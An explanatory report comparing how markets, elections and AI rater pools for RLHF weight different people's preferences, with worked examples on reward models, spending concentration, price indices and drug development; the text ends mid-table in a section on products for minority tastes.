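# Whose preferences count in markets, elections and AI rater pools

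## What does it mean for a channel to count someone's preferences?

Markets, elections and the training of AI models on human feedback all turn the preferences of many people into a goal that an organisation or a machine then pursues. A firm makes what sells, a government carries out the programme that won it office, and a language model produces the kind of answer that its human judges liked. In this report, a *channel* is any process of this sort.

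No channel gives everyone the same say. People with more money buy more. Citizens who stay home on election day and residents without the right to vote add nothing to the count. AI developers learn mostly from the people they hire to judge outputs, who are a tiny fraction of the people who will use the model. A group's *weight* in a channel is its share of the total money buyers spend, ballots voters cast, or judgments a developer collects. A group can have a large weight even if its preferences are foolish or weakly held.

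### Dollars, ballots and comparisons

People express their preferences with dollars in a market and with ballots in an election. James Buchanan (1954) contrasted the two in *Vote et marché*, the French translation of an article on individual choice. A buyer can spread an income over hundreds of goods, but a dollar spent on bread is no longer available for shoes. A voter gets a new ballot for each decision but usually cannot split it. If buyers faced the same limit, each would have to spend everything on a single good in each period, and Buchanan expected that most of the goods on sale would then disappear.

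In AI training, the usual unit is the *comparison*, in which a person, here called a *rater*, sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Raters sometimes rank a longer list. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers often break such a ranking into pairs. One ranking of four outputs then becomes six comparisons.

The units also differ in whom the choice is for. Buyers choose for themselves and get what they picked, while voters choose for a whole group. Buchanan thought this could change which preferences voters express, and gave the example of a man who votes for prohibition but keeps visiting his bootlegger. Raters are closer to voters in this respect, since their judgments shape answers that other people will receive.

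People have compared spending to voting for more than a century. Frank Fetter, an American economist, wrote that "the market is a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote" in his *Principles of Economics*, which the Mises Institute's *Frank A. Fetter (1863-1949)* dates to 1904. He had in mind the Consumers' League, whose members refused to buy goods from unsanitary workshops. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, adopted the idea in *Socialism* (1922). Its chapter *Economic Democracy* treats each penny as a ballot paper and credits Fetter in a footnote. In the *Preface to the Second German Edition* of 1932, Mises conceded, "True, there is no equality of vote in this democracy; some have plural votes." He defended this inequality by arguing that the extra votes are themselves an election result, because under capitalism people get rich, and stay rich, only by supplying what consumers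 want.

That defence explains how a rich buyer got the extra votes, but the buyer still has them, and the earlier "elections" that made the buyer rich were also weighted by spending. Buchanan found the analogy only partly apt for a different reason, because it emphasizes unequal power and obscures every other difference between buying and voting. He largely agreed with Mises that people normally have unequal power in markets and, at least ideally, equal power in voting.

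### From comparisons to a trained model

The AI channel needs more explanation, because a comparison passes through several stages before it affects anything. A large language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge body of human writing, a stage that developers call pre-training. The result writes fluently but also reproduces whatever harmful or useless patterns the writing contained. Developers then adjust it, most often with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the simplest version in four steps:

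1. Raters compare or rank outputs of the model by some criterion, such as which one is less harmful.
2. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgments in some way, for instance by majority rule.
3. From the results the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that can give a score to any possible output.
4. The developer fine-tunes the language model, changing its parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs that score highly.

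*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), an increasingly popular method related to RLHF, skips the last two steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

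P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. During fine-tuning, the developer then rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for drifting too far from its starting point.

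### Admission, volume and conversion

How much a person's preferences count in a channel depends on whether that person is allowed to take part, how much they contribute, and how far their contribution moves the outcome. A channel can be quite equal in one of these respects and very unequal in another.

*Admission* determines who may take part. A market admits people who have money, and an election admits people who have the *franchise*, the legal right to vote. The developer chooses who joins a *rater pool*, the set of people whose judgments enter a training run, and nobody has a general right to join. Coyne lists the decisions this involves: how many raters to use, what qualifications to require, whether to draw people at random or to match the wider population, and whether to drop a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. A rater can therefore be admitted and later removed for disagreeing.

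*Volume* is the amount that each participant puts in. A buyer's volume is limited only by the buyer's means. A voter can cast one ballot or none, so differences in volume depend on *turnout*, the share of eligible voters who vote. Buchanan argued that abstaining is easy because the group will reach a decision whether or not any one person takes part, and a single voter seldom sees a definite gain or loss from voting. He saw no room for abstention in a market, where the decision rests on the buyer alone.

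A rater's weight in training a reward model depends on volume, the number of comparisons the rater completes. The standard training objective, as Halpern and colleagues write it out, is a sum over comparisons, each made up of a prompt, the output the rater preferred and the output that lost. It doesn't include the rater's identity, so someone who completes 5,000 comparisons has a hundred times the weight of someone who completes 50, unless the developer corrects for the difference.

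*Conversion* is the step from input to outcome. Two groups can put in the same amount and get very different results. Mises made this his main reservation about the voting analogy in a later treatise, *Human Action*. He argued that only votes for the winning side directly shape policy in an election, while no penny is wasted in a market, where publishers print detective stories for the majority and lyrical poetry for the few. Buchanan accepted this for goods that producers can make in small amounts. But he allowed that when a product needs a minimum number of buyers to survive, a dollar can later be lost much as a ballot for the losing candidate is. The buyer gets the item once, but may later find that nobody makes it any more. This exception seems important, since many products have fixed costs that a few buyers cannot cover.

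It is harder to see how RLHF converts preferences. The method assumes that one true reward function lies behind everybody's judgments and treats disagreement as noise. When raters want different things, fitting a single reward model to all of them combines their preferences. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider this way of combining them opaque or flawed.

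Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and six prefer A while four prefer B. The developer may reduce this to a single label, "A is better", and the data then contain no record of the four who disagreed. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this. If the developer keeps the split instead, the reward model learns to score A about 0.41 points higher than B, which corresponds to a 60% preference for A.

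Fine-tuning can still magnify that gap. Halpern and colleagues describe a setting, written β, that controls how hard fine-tuning pushes the model towards high scores. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr). Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers and that the model originally gave them equally often. The odds of A over B after fine-tuning are then 1.5 to the power β:

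| Setting of β | Raters who prefer A | Model's answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% |

When β is 10, the taste of 40% of raters appears in about 2% of answers, even though the developer kept all their comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues show that, with more than two candidate answers, unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the Bradley–Terry method ranks each answer by its average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda rule from voting theory. It tends to favour answers that most raters find acceptable over answers that one group loves and another dislikes, so a group with distinctive tastes may gain less from its comparisons than a group with ordinary tastes.

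### The representation ratio

A group that supplies 30% of a channel's input may have too much weight or too little, depending on how large the group is. The *representation ratio* puts the two shares together:

representation ratio = group's share of the weight ÷ group's share of the reference population

The *reference population* is the set of people used as the benchmark, such as a country's adults or a model's users. A ratio of 1 means that a group has its proportional share, and a ratio of 2 means it has twice that. Admission and volume affect the ratio because they change how much a group puts in. Conversion does not affect it, so a minority with a ratio of 1 can still lose every election.

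An invented town has 100 residents, 20 of them rich and 80 poor. The rich do 60% of the spending. In elections, 80% of the rich and 50% of the poor vote, so the rich cast 16 ballots and the poor cast 40. A developer trains an AI model on comparisons from ten residents, one rich and nine poor, who each do the same amount of work.

| Channel | Rich share of the weight | Ratio for the rich | Ratio for the poor | Average rich resident's weight, with the average poor resident's set at 1 |
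|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 60% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Election | 28.6% | 1.43 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| Rater pool | 10% | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

The same 20 people have three times their proportional share in the market, somewhat more than their share in the election, and half their share in the rater pool.

The two ratios in each row are linked because their average, weighted by group size, is always 1, so one group can exceed its share only if the other falls below its own. A group's size also limits how high its ratio can go. If the poor supplied every rater, their ratio would be only 1.25 (100% divided by 80%), while the ratio of the rich could reach 5. A ratio of 1.13 for a large majority is therefore closer to total dominance than it looks, which is a reason to read the last column alongside the ratios.

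The rater-pool row also depends heavily on the assumption that raters do equal work. If the one rich rater is fast, has free evenings and completes 300 of the 1,000 comparisons, the rich share of the weight rises to 30%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.5, although the list of raters hasn't changed. A headcount of raters is therefore a poor guide to weight.

The choice of reference population can matter just as much. Suppose that 20 of the poor residents have no right to vote, and that the 40 poor ballots come from the other 60. The ratio of the rich in the election is still 1.43 when measured against all residents, but it falls to 1.14 when measured against eligible voters only, of whom the rich make up a quarter. The ballots are the same in both cases, and the second figure is lower only because the benchmark leaves out the people who cannot vote. Eligible voters are a sensible reference population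 for a study of turnout, but a study that uses them cannot detect any inequality in admission.

The right benchmark is less obvious for an AI model than for an election. The raters are a sample, and the reward model has to generalise from them to everyone who will use the system. If 40 residents use the town's model and 16 of them are rich, the rich are 40% of the users and 10% of the raters. Their ratio is 0.25 if users are the benchmark, compared with 0.5 if the whole town is. Conitzer and colleagues start from a still broader group, the *stakeholder population*, which is everyone whom the system will affect and whose preferences would ideally count. They suggest choosing a smaller group whose feedback would produce roughly the same model, since a developer can rarely ask every stakeholder.

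The town's ratios change under that standard if the model affects 10,000 people and the 100 residents are only the ones who live near the developer. The rich residents are then 0.2% of the stakeholders and supply 10% of the raters, so their ratio is 50. The poor residents' ratio is 112.5, and the ratio for the other 9,900 people is zero.

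## How much more does a rich buyer count than a poor one?

Someone who spends nine times as much as a neighbour has nine times the weight in a market. Economists also measure weight indirectly, by working out how much more a planner would have to care about the rich buyer than about the poor one to hand out exactly the goods that people ended up with. Under one common assumption about how people benefit from money, the answer is again nine times, but under others it is much higher.

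### The planner behind the market

In a competitive market, nobody is big enough to set prices. Negishi (1960) proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that such a market reaches the same outcome as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's *utility*, a number for how well off a person is. Each person's weight is the inverse of their *marginal utility of income*, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar. Rich people usually gain less from another dollar, so they get larger weights.

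Take two invented buyers, Ana with wealth of 9 and Ben with wealth of 1, who can buy wine and bread. A unit of either costs 1 to make and sells for 1. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that 10% more of a good adds the same utility however much of it they already have:

- Ana's utility = 0.8 ln(wine) + 0.2 ln(bread)
- Ben's utility = 0.2 ln(wine) + 0.8 ln(bread)

People with this kind of utility split their money in fixed proportions, so Ana spends 80% of hers on wine and Ben spends 20% of his.

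| | Wine | Bread |
|---|---|---|
| Ana buys | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Ben buys | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Total if Ana and Ben had 5 each | 5 | 5 |

Wine draws 74% of spending, against 50% if the two had equal wealth.

A planner with the resources to make ten units is told to maximise 9 × Ana's utility + 1 × Ben's utility, which equals 7.2 ln(Ana's wine) + 1.8 ln(Ana's bread) + 0.2 ln(Ben's wine) + 0.8 ln(Ben's bread). This sum is largest when the ten units are divided in proportion to the numbers in front of the logarithms. The planner therefore gives Ana 7.2 units of wine and 1.8 of bread, and gives Ben 0.2 and 0.8, the same amounts they bought. A planner who gave Ana and Ben equal weight would make five units of each good.

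In general, a buyer's weight is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the extra utility they get from the last dollar they spend. A buyer who spends sensibly gets the same μ from every good, because otherwise they could gain by moving a dollar from one good to another. One more unit of a good with price p therefore adds μ × p to their utility. The planner has allocated goods so that one more unit adds the same amount to the weighted total whoever receives it. So weight × μ × p is equal for Ana and Ben, and since they face the same prices, weight × μ must be equal too. With logarithmic utility, μ is 1 divided by wealth, so weight is proportional to wealth.

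Money may lose its value to a person faster than that. If μ falls with wealth raised to some power, the weight rises with wealth raised to the same power:

| Marginal utility of income is proportional to | Ana's weight, with Ben's set at 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (a dollar helps everyone equally) | 1 |
| 1 / wealth | 9 |
| 1 / wealth^1.5 | 27 |
| 1 / wealth² | 81 |

Ana and Ben can buy the same amounts of wine and bread in every row, with Ana supplying 90% of the spending and 74% of the total going to wine. The rows differ in how strongly a planner would have to favor Ana to approve of this result. If she barely notices her last few dollars, only a planner who cared far more about her than about Ben would leave them with her when he has so little.

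Negishi used the result to prove that a competitive market has an equilibrium. In his proof, he starts with arbitrary weights, finds the planner's best allocation, and works out what each person's goods would cost. He then raises the weight of anyone whose goods cost less than their income and lowers the weight of anyone whose goods cost more. With equal weights, Ana and Ben would each receive goods worth 5, which leaves Ana with 4 unspent and Ben 4 short, so Ana's weight has to go up. Negishi showed that some set of weights makes every budget balance, and in this example those weights are 9 for Ana and 1 for Ben.

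These numbers depend on how we measure utility. If we double every number on Ana's utility scale, her weight halves and nothing else changes. The claim that she counts 9 or 27 times as much as Ben therefore needs a scale that applies to both of them, and many economists doubt that one exists. In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) defend the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal to measure utility in just noticeable differences and count each one equally, whoever experiences it. A starving person would notice ten cents' worth of bread, while someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar's worth.

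Weber's law also gives some support to logarithmic utility. This finding from nineteenth-century psychology holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Argenziano and Gilboa show that if people perceive quantities of goods in this way, their utility is logarithmic. If everyone is also equally sensitive to at least one good, each person's weight equals the amount of that good they have. When the good is money saved for the future, the market follows the rule "one dollar, one vote". However, Weber studied tasks such as telling two weights apart by hand, and it's a big step from there to how much a person gains from being richer.

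Negishi's theorem supports only limited conclusions, because in his model any allocation where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off maximises *some* weighted sum. Argenziano and Gilboa give the extreme case of an economy where money is the only good. Nobody has anything to trade, yet whatever distribution people start with still maximises such a sum. They conclude that competitive markets leave existing inequality in place but do not generate it. Trade did not make Ana rich in the example either, since she started with 9. Mises's reply, that earlier buyers gave the rich their money, concerns how she came to have it, which a single-period model does not cover.

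Negishi also assumed that producing more of something never makes it cheaper per unit. This is false for medicines and many other products with large development costs.

### How concentrated is spending in the United States?

Published estimates of the share of spending that comes from the top 10% of American earners differ by a factor of about two, even though spending, unlike marginal utility, should be directly measurable.

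The highest estimates of the top 10% of earners' share of US consumer spending come from Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics. According to Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025), he put the share at 49.2% in the second quarter of 2025, the highest in data going back to 1989. Moody's later changed its method to account better for taxes, and a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished gives the revised figure for 2025 as 45.8%.

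The lowest estimate of the top 10%'s share of consumer spending is 22.9% in 2024. It comes from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they spend. An experimental government series that combines the surveys with the national accounts puts the share at 25.7% in 2023. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*, reviews both sets of figures.

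| Estimate | Top 10%'s share of spending | Ratio for the top 10% | Ratio for the other 90% | Average top-10% household's weight, with the average other household's set at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, mid-2025, old method | 49.2% | 4.9 | 0.56 | 8.7 |
| Moody's, 2025, new method | 45.8% | 4.6 | 0.60 | 7.6 |
| Combined government series, 2023 | 25.7% | 2.6 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| Consumer Expenditure Surveys, 2024 | 22.9% | 2.3 | 0.86 | 2.7 |

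The reference population here is American households. High-earning households tend to have more members, so the ratios per person would be somewhat lower.

The estimates differ mostly because Moody's calculates spending indirectly. It takes each income group's disposable income, subtracts the saving it estimates from Federal Reserve data on assets, and counts the rest as spending. Any error in income or saving therefore becomes an error in spending. The old method was vulnerable to errors in income. Hoham and Yang explain in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* that high earners have a smaller share of disposable income once an analyst subtracts each household's taxes.

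Sceptics of the claim that the top 10% do nearly half of all spending often cite an argument by the economist Antoine Levy, set out in the column republished by Advisor Perspectives. The top 10% receive about half of all income before tax, but only 30% to 37% after taxes and government transfers, by most estimates. They also save a larger share of their income than other people do, so their share of spending should be even lower. That would cap their representation ratio at about 3.7, below even the 4.6 implied by the revised Moody's figure.

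This objection seems strong but not decisive. Rich people can also spend out of wealth, by selling shares that have gone up or borrowing against them, and the national accounts leave capital gains out of disposable income. Zandi himself trusts the upward trend in his estimates more than their level.

The surveys have the opposite problem, because they probably miss much of what rich people spend. Horwich notes that spending in the surveys is now less than 60% of consumer spending in the national accounts. Part of that gap is definitional, since the surveys leave out health care that employers or the government pay for. Respondents also forget things, and those with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to discuss their finances. Hoham and Yang found that the top 20% of earners receive about 47% of all income in the Consumer Expenditure Surveys but 60% in the Federal Reserve's Survey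 of Consumer Finances, which covers affluent households better.

The combined government series corrects the definitions by adding items such as employer-paid health insurance. But it still uses the surveys to estimate how spending varies with income, so it probably underrepresents the rich too. The similarity between its figure and the survey figure is therefore weak evidence that the survey figure is right.

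Hoham and Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas applied the Moody's approach with their own tax correction. They attribute 57% of consumption since 2020 to the top 20% of earners, or 2.9 times an equal share, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 38.3%, or 1.9 times. Their result is close to Zandi's, but both treat spending as a remainder, so the agreement cannot confirm that the method works.

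The two approaches disagree about the trend as well. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports Zandi's estimate that the top 20% now account for 60% of spending, up from 50% before the dot-com bubble. Hoham and Yang find a smaller rise, from 53% in the 1990s to 57%. In the combined government series, the top 10%'s share was 26.3% in 2000, slightly higher than in 2023.

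A ratio between 2.5 and 4 for the top 10% seems most plausible, because the surveys undercount the rich and Levy's argument lowers the Moody's figure. But none of these sources sorts households by wealth, which Negishi's weights depend on in the logarithmic case. A retired couple with a large fortune and a modest income can fall outside the top 10% by income and still spend more than most people in it.

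### Across the world

Spending is more unequal across the world than within the United States. According to World Bank estimates for 2005, the richest fifth of humanity accounted for roughly 77% of private consumption and the poorest fifth for about 1.5%. The average person in the top fifth therefore consumed about 3.8 times the world average, and the average person in the bottom fifth about 0.08 times, which gave the richer person around 50 times the weight of the poorer one. The gap has probably narrowed since then, as incomes in China and India have grown quickly.

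Some economists who model climate policy deliberately give the rich more weight than the poor. Stanton (2010) describes their models as giving every individual the same utility function, with diminishing returns to consumption. If everyone were weighted equally, the best policy in such a model would be an immediate transfer of wealth from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happened to the climate. Argenziano and Gilboa explain that modellers sometimes use Negishi's weights to avoid this result, because they consider such a transfer impractical and a separate question.

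A commentary on Stanton's work in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series disputes that reasoning. It argues that a good policy gives equal weight to its effects on each person's utility, even if no redistribution will ever happen. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure a policy by what it does for people, since a flood in Bangladesh shouldn't count for less just because nobody will move money there.

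### Plutocratic price indices

Official consumer price indexes also usually weight households by how much they spend, as the economist S. J. Prais pointed out in a 1959 article, *Whose Cost of Living?* Economists call such an index *plutocratic* and one that counts every household equally *democratic*.

The weighting follows from how statisticians build the index. They add up what all households spend on each good and use the totals to average the price changes. Working from the totals gives the same result as calculating an inflation rate for each household and then averaging those rates by spending:

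official inflation = sum over households of (household's share of total spending × household's own inflation rate)

If wine goes up by 10% and bread stays the same, Ana's cost of living rises by 8%, because she spends 80% of her money on wine. Ben's rises by 2%. A plutocratic index shows inflation of 7.4%, while a democratic one shows 5%. If bread goes up by 10% instead, Ben's costs rise by 8% and Ana's by 2%, but the plutocratic index shows only 2.6%.

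An economist who wants to know how much of the growth in total spending is due to higher prices needs the plutocratic index. That index is harder to defend as a measure of the typical household's cost of living, or as a basis for raising pensions that go mainly to people with modest incomes. The two indices differ only when the prices of what rich and poor households buy rise at different rates, so in some years the choice makes little difference.

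The US Consumer Price Index takes its spending weights from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys. If those surveys miss much of what the rich spend, the index gives rich households less weight than it would with perfect data.

### Weight by shares owned

Firms also answer to their shareholders, who get one vote per share at most companies. Share ownership is far more concentrated than spending.

In its Distributional Financial Accounts, the Federal Reserve estimates who owns what. According to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, Federal Reserve staff take each group's share of assets from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which runs every three years, and apply those shares to quarterly national totals. They interpolate the shares between surveys and forecast them after the latest one, so small quarterly movements mean little.

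In the first quarter of 2026, the bottom half of households by wealth held 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares and the next 40% held 11.6%, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That leaves 87.3% for the top 10%. The top 1% alone held 50.2% in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED. The other groups' shares were the same in both quarters, so the table uses the 2025 figures throughout.

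| Households by wealth | Share of equities and mutual funds, third quarter of 2025 | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50.2% | 50 |
| Next 9% | 37.1% | 4.1 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | 0.29 |
| Bottom 50% | 1.1% | 0.02 |

An average household in the top 1% has about 2,300 times the weight of an average household in the bottom half. The share held by households between the middle and the top 10% has also fallen. It was 17.2% in 1989 and peaked at 21.2% in 2002.

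These ratios somewhat overstate the concentration, because the accounts list workplace pensions separately and many middle-income people own shares only through a pension. Owning shares also doesn't always mean voting them, because mutual fund managers normally vote on behalf of their investors. This gives a few large fund companies a good deal of the voting power.

Shareholders and customers influence different decisions, so multiplying their weights together makes no sense. Most shareholders want profit, and a firm earns profit by making what sells, so shareholders often push firms in the same direction as customers' spending does. Shareholders' weight matters more when they and customers want different things, for example when a firm can raise its prices without losing many buyers.

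People also tend to spend more when their assets gain value. McGeever reports in *Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending* that the value of American households' equities rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. More than 87% of those equities belong to the richest 10% of households. A rising stock market can therefore give rich buyers more weight even when nobody's wages change.

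## What gets made when spending sets the weights?

Medicines, films and car models cost money to develop before the first one exists, and Negishi's model does not allow for this *fixed cost*. A firm will pay the fixed cost only if it expects sales to cover it. Otherwise nobody can have the product, including people who would pay what one more unit costs to make.

Suppose Ana has wealth of 9 and Ben has wealth of 1. They get different illnesses, and each would pay a fifth of their wealth for a cure. Developing either cure costs 1, and the pills then cost almost nothing to make. Ana would pay 1.8, so a firm develops her cure. Ben would pay 0.2, so no firm develops his, even if his illness is much worse. A firm would need five patients like Ben to break even. Ben's small budget still bought him some bread and wine, but it can't buy him a cure that no firm has developed.

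### Market size and new medicines

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, model this decision for drug research. Any firm can work on any disease, and whichever firm finds a better drug earns the profits until a rival improves on it. Firms add research until another dollar of it would no longer pay. This gives a short formula for each disease:

new drugs per year = (new drugs per dollar of research × yearly profit from the best drug) − interest rate

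If the right-hand side is negative, nobody does any research on the disease.

Patients in the model spend a fixed share of their income on drugs, so profit depends on their total income. A disease with one million patients who earn $50,000 a year therefore attracts as much research as an equally tractable disease with 50 million patients who earn $1,000.

The formula also has a cut-off, below which a disease gets no new drugs. Suppose that $1 billion of research yields one new drug on average and the interest rate is 5%. A disease worth $1 billion a year in profit gets 0.95 new drugs a year. One worth $100 million gets a new drug every 20 years, and one worth $50 million never gets any.

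This is hard to test with sales figures, because a good drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn instead used the ageing of the American baby boomers, which no drug company caused. They sorted drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the late 1990s to work out how much each age group spends on each category. Keeping those patterns fixed, they calculated how the potential market for each category grew or shrank between 1970 and 2000 as the age groups' incomes changed. They then compared these changes with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved over the same period.

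A 1% larger potential market led to roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs, and 4–6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States. A 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in the actual market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual market size. Drugs with new ingredients responded most to market size at the time of approval and five years later. Since development takes 10 to 15 years, firms seem to plan for buyers 10 to 20 years ahead.

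Later work found a weaker response. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues measured the market by what patients, insurers and governments were willing to spend on a drug while it was under patent. They estimate that a 1% larger market brings about 0.25% more new drugs. If that held for markets of every size, a market a tenth the size of another would get 44% fewer new drugs, compared with 90% fewer if new drugs were proportional to market size. The smaller estimate seems the safer guide to ordinary differences between markets, because its measure of market size is closer to the revenue a firm can expect.

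Basic science may not follow spending at all. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) studied how biomedical research responded when Medicare Part D, a US programme that pays for older people's prescriptions, changed the size of different drug markets. They found no causal effect in the following decade. So buyers' money seems to matter most when a firm decides whether to turn a discovery into a product.

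None of these estimates is very informative about diseases whose patients can pay almost nothing, where the cut-off in the formula matters more than the slope.

### Diseases whose patients cannot pay

The FDA has approved more than 1,000 new chemical entities since 2008, and only 13 targeted neglected diseases, malaria or tuberculosis. This count comes from Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026), which argues for more support for non-profit drug developers.

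By comparison, 1.41 billion people, about one in six, needed treatment or prevention for neglected tropical diseases in 2024, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) statement in allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action* (2026). Many of them need drugs that already exist, so the figure overstates the demand for new ones, but 13 approvals in about 18 years is still very few.

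Most of the money for research on these diseases comes from people who don't have them. Total funding was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Governments supplied 63% of it, which Impact Global Health calls a record low.

Drug companies' spending on neglected-disease research fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*. Tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, short of the $5 billion a year governments had agreed to target, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). These figures mostly predate the near-complete withdrawal of US government support in 2025, which Devpolicy Blog describes as a severe shock to non-profit developers.

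An existing drug can also go out of production. Sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread in sub-Saharan Africa, is usually fatal without treatment. For decades the main drug for its late stage was melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed roughly one in twenty patients who took it. Eflornithine began as a possible cancer drug and turned out to be a much safer treatment for the most common form of sleeping sickness. The FDA approved it for that use in 1990, but the patients were poor and the manufacturer stopped making it in the mid-1990s.

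In 2000 the FDA approved an eflornithine cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair, a product with paying customers in rich countries. The next year, after a campaign by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the drug company Aventis agreed with the WHO to donate the injectable form for sleeping sickness. Throughout these years the drug worked and people were dying of the disease, but its supply depended on whether anyone other than the patients would pay.

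Donors have since achieved a lot. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit developer based in Geneva, started work on sleeping sickness in 2005 by searching the drug company Sanofi's library of compounds, as Swissinfo reports. Cases have fallen by 98% since 1999, according to the WHO, though screening and fly control also contributed. But a small number of donors provided nearly 80% of development assistance for neglected tropical diseases between 2018 and 2024, so decisions by a few governments can undo much of this progress.

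### New products for richer households

Fixed costs also affect ordinary shopping. A supermarket brand costs much less to develop than a medicine, but its maker still needs enough buyers to justify launching it. If rich people's spending grows fastest, firms have a reason to aim new products at them.

Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, tested this with records from about 50,000 American households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2015. Among products on sale in consecutive years, prices rose by 1.87% a year for the poorest fifth of households and 1.21% for the richest fifth. At those rates, the poorest fifth's prices rise about 7% relative to the richest fifth's over 11 years. The richest fifth also spent nearly 10% of their money on newly launched products, compared with about 8% for the poorest fifth. The gap in inflation widens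 from about 0.66 to 0.88 percentage points a year when Jaravel includes what the added variety is worth to buyers.

The scanned goods cover only about 7% to 13% of household spending. Using price data for everything households buy, Jaravel found a smaller gap of about 0.35 points a year. That gap is still large enough for plutocratic and democratic price indices to diverge.

Jaravel argues that as rich people had more to spend, growing demand for their favourite goods held prices down rather than pushing them up. The demand attracted new products, and competition from those products cut the profit margins on existing ones. To test whether demand was the cause, he used a method similar to Acemoglu and Linn's. He held the spending patterns of groups defined by age, education, race and region at their initial levels, and looked at how demand changed as some groups grew faster than others. When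 demand grew one percentage point faster, inflation on existing products was 0.42 points lower. He estimates that this process explains slightly more than half of the inflation gap in the scanner data.

Sales of organic food, for example, grew by 11.2% a year over the period, compared with 2.8% for all food. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015. Lower inflation in organic food held down the official price index for food, and therefore the annual increase in food stamps, the US benefit that helps poor households buy groceries. Jaravel points out that most people who receive food stamps don't buy organic products.

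### Unusual tastes

People with unusual tastes can lose out even when they are as rich as everyone else. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel 1999) gives an example in which a seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people will buy only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so the town has one apple seller. Then five people arrive who will buy only bananas. A banana seller opens and attracts ten customers, leaving the apple seller with five. The apple seller closes, and the five apple lovers get nothing, though they have as much money as before and still want to spend it on apples.

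A *preference externality* is the effect each buyer has on others by changing which products are worth supplying. Waldfogel studied it across 246 American radio markets in 1997. Stations aimed at black listeners attracted 61% of black listening and about 3% of everyone else's. An extra million black residents was associated with 6.9 more of these stations and raised the share of black residents listening at any time by about three percentage points. An extra million white residents (here meaning everyone who isn't black) had no measurable effect on black listening.

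It is less clear whether groups actively harm each other. An extra million black residents was also associated with 12.8 fewer white-targeted stations, as in the apple example. But white listening didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, probably because white listeners still had so many stations.

A fair planner would also give a small group fewer stations, since each station would serve fewer people. To measure the bias, *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) returns to the idea of a planner behind the market. It starts with a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500, where neither group ever wants the other's products. Every product costs 100 to launch and sells for 1. The first product aimed at a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second an extra eighth, the third an extra sixteenth, and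 so on. Each group's products split its customers equally.

| Number of products for the group | Majority customers added by the last one | Revenue per majority product | Minority customers added by the last one | Revenue per minority product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 125 | 188 | 63 | 94 |
| 3 | 63 | 146 | 31 | 73 |
| 4 | 31 | 117 | 16 | 59 |
| 5 | 16 | 97 | 8 | 48 |

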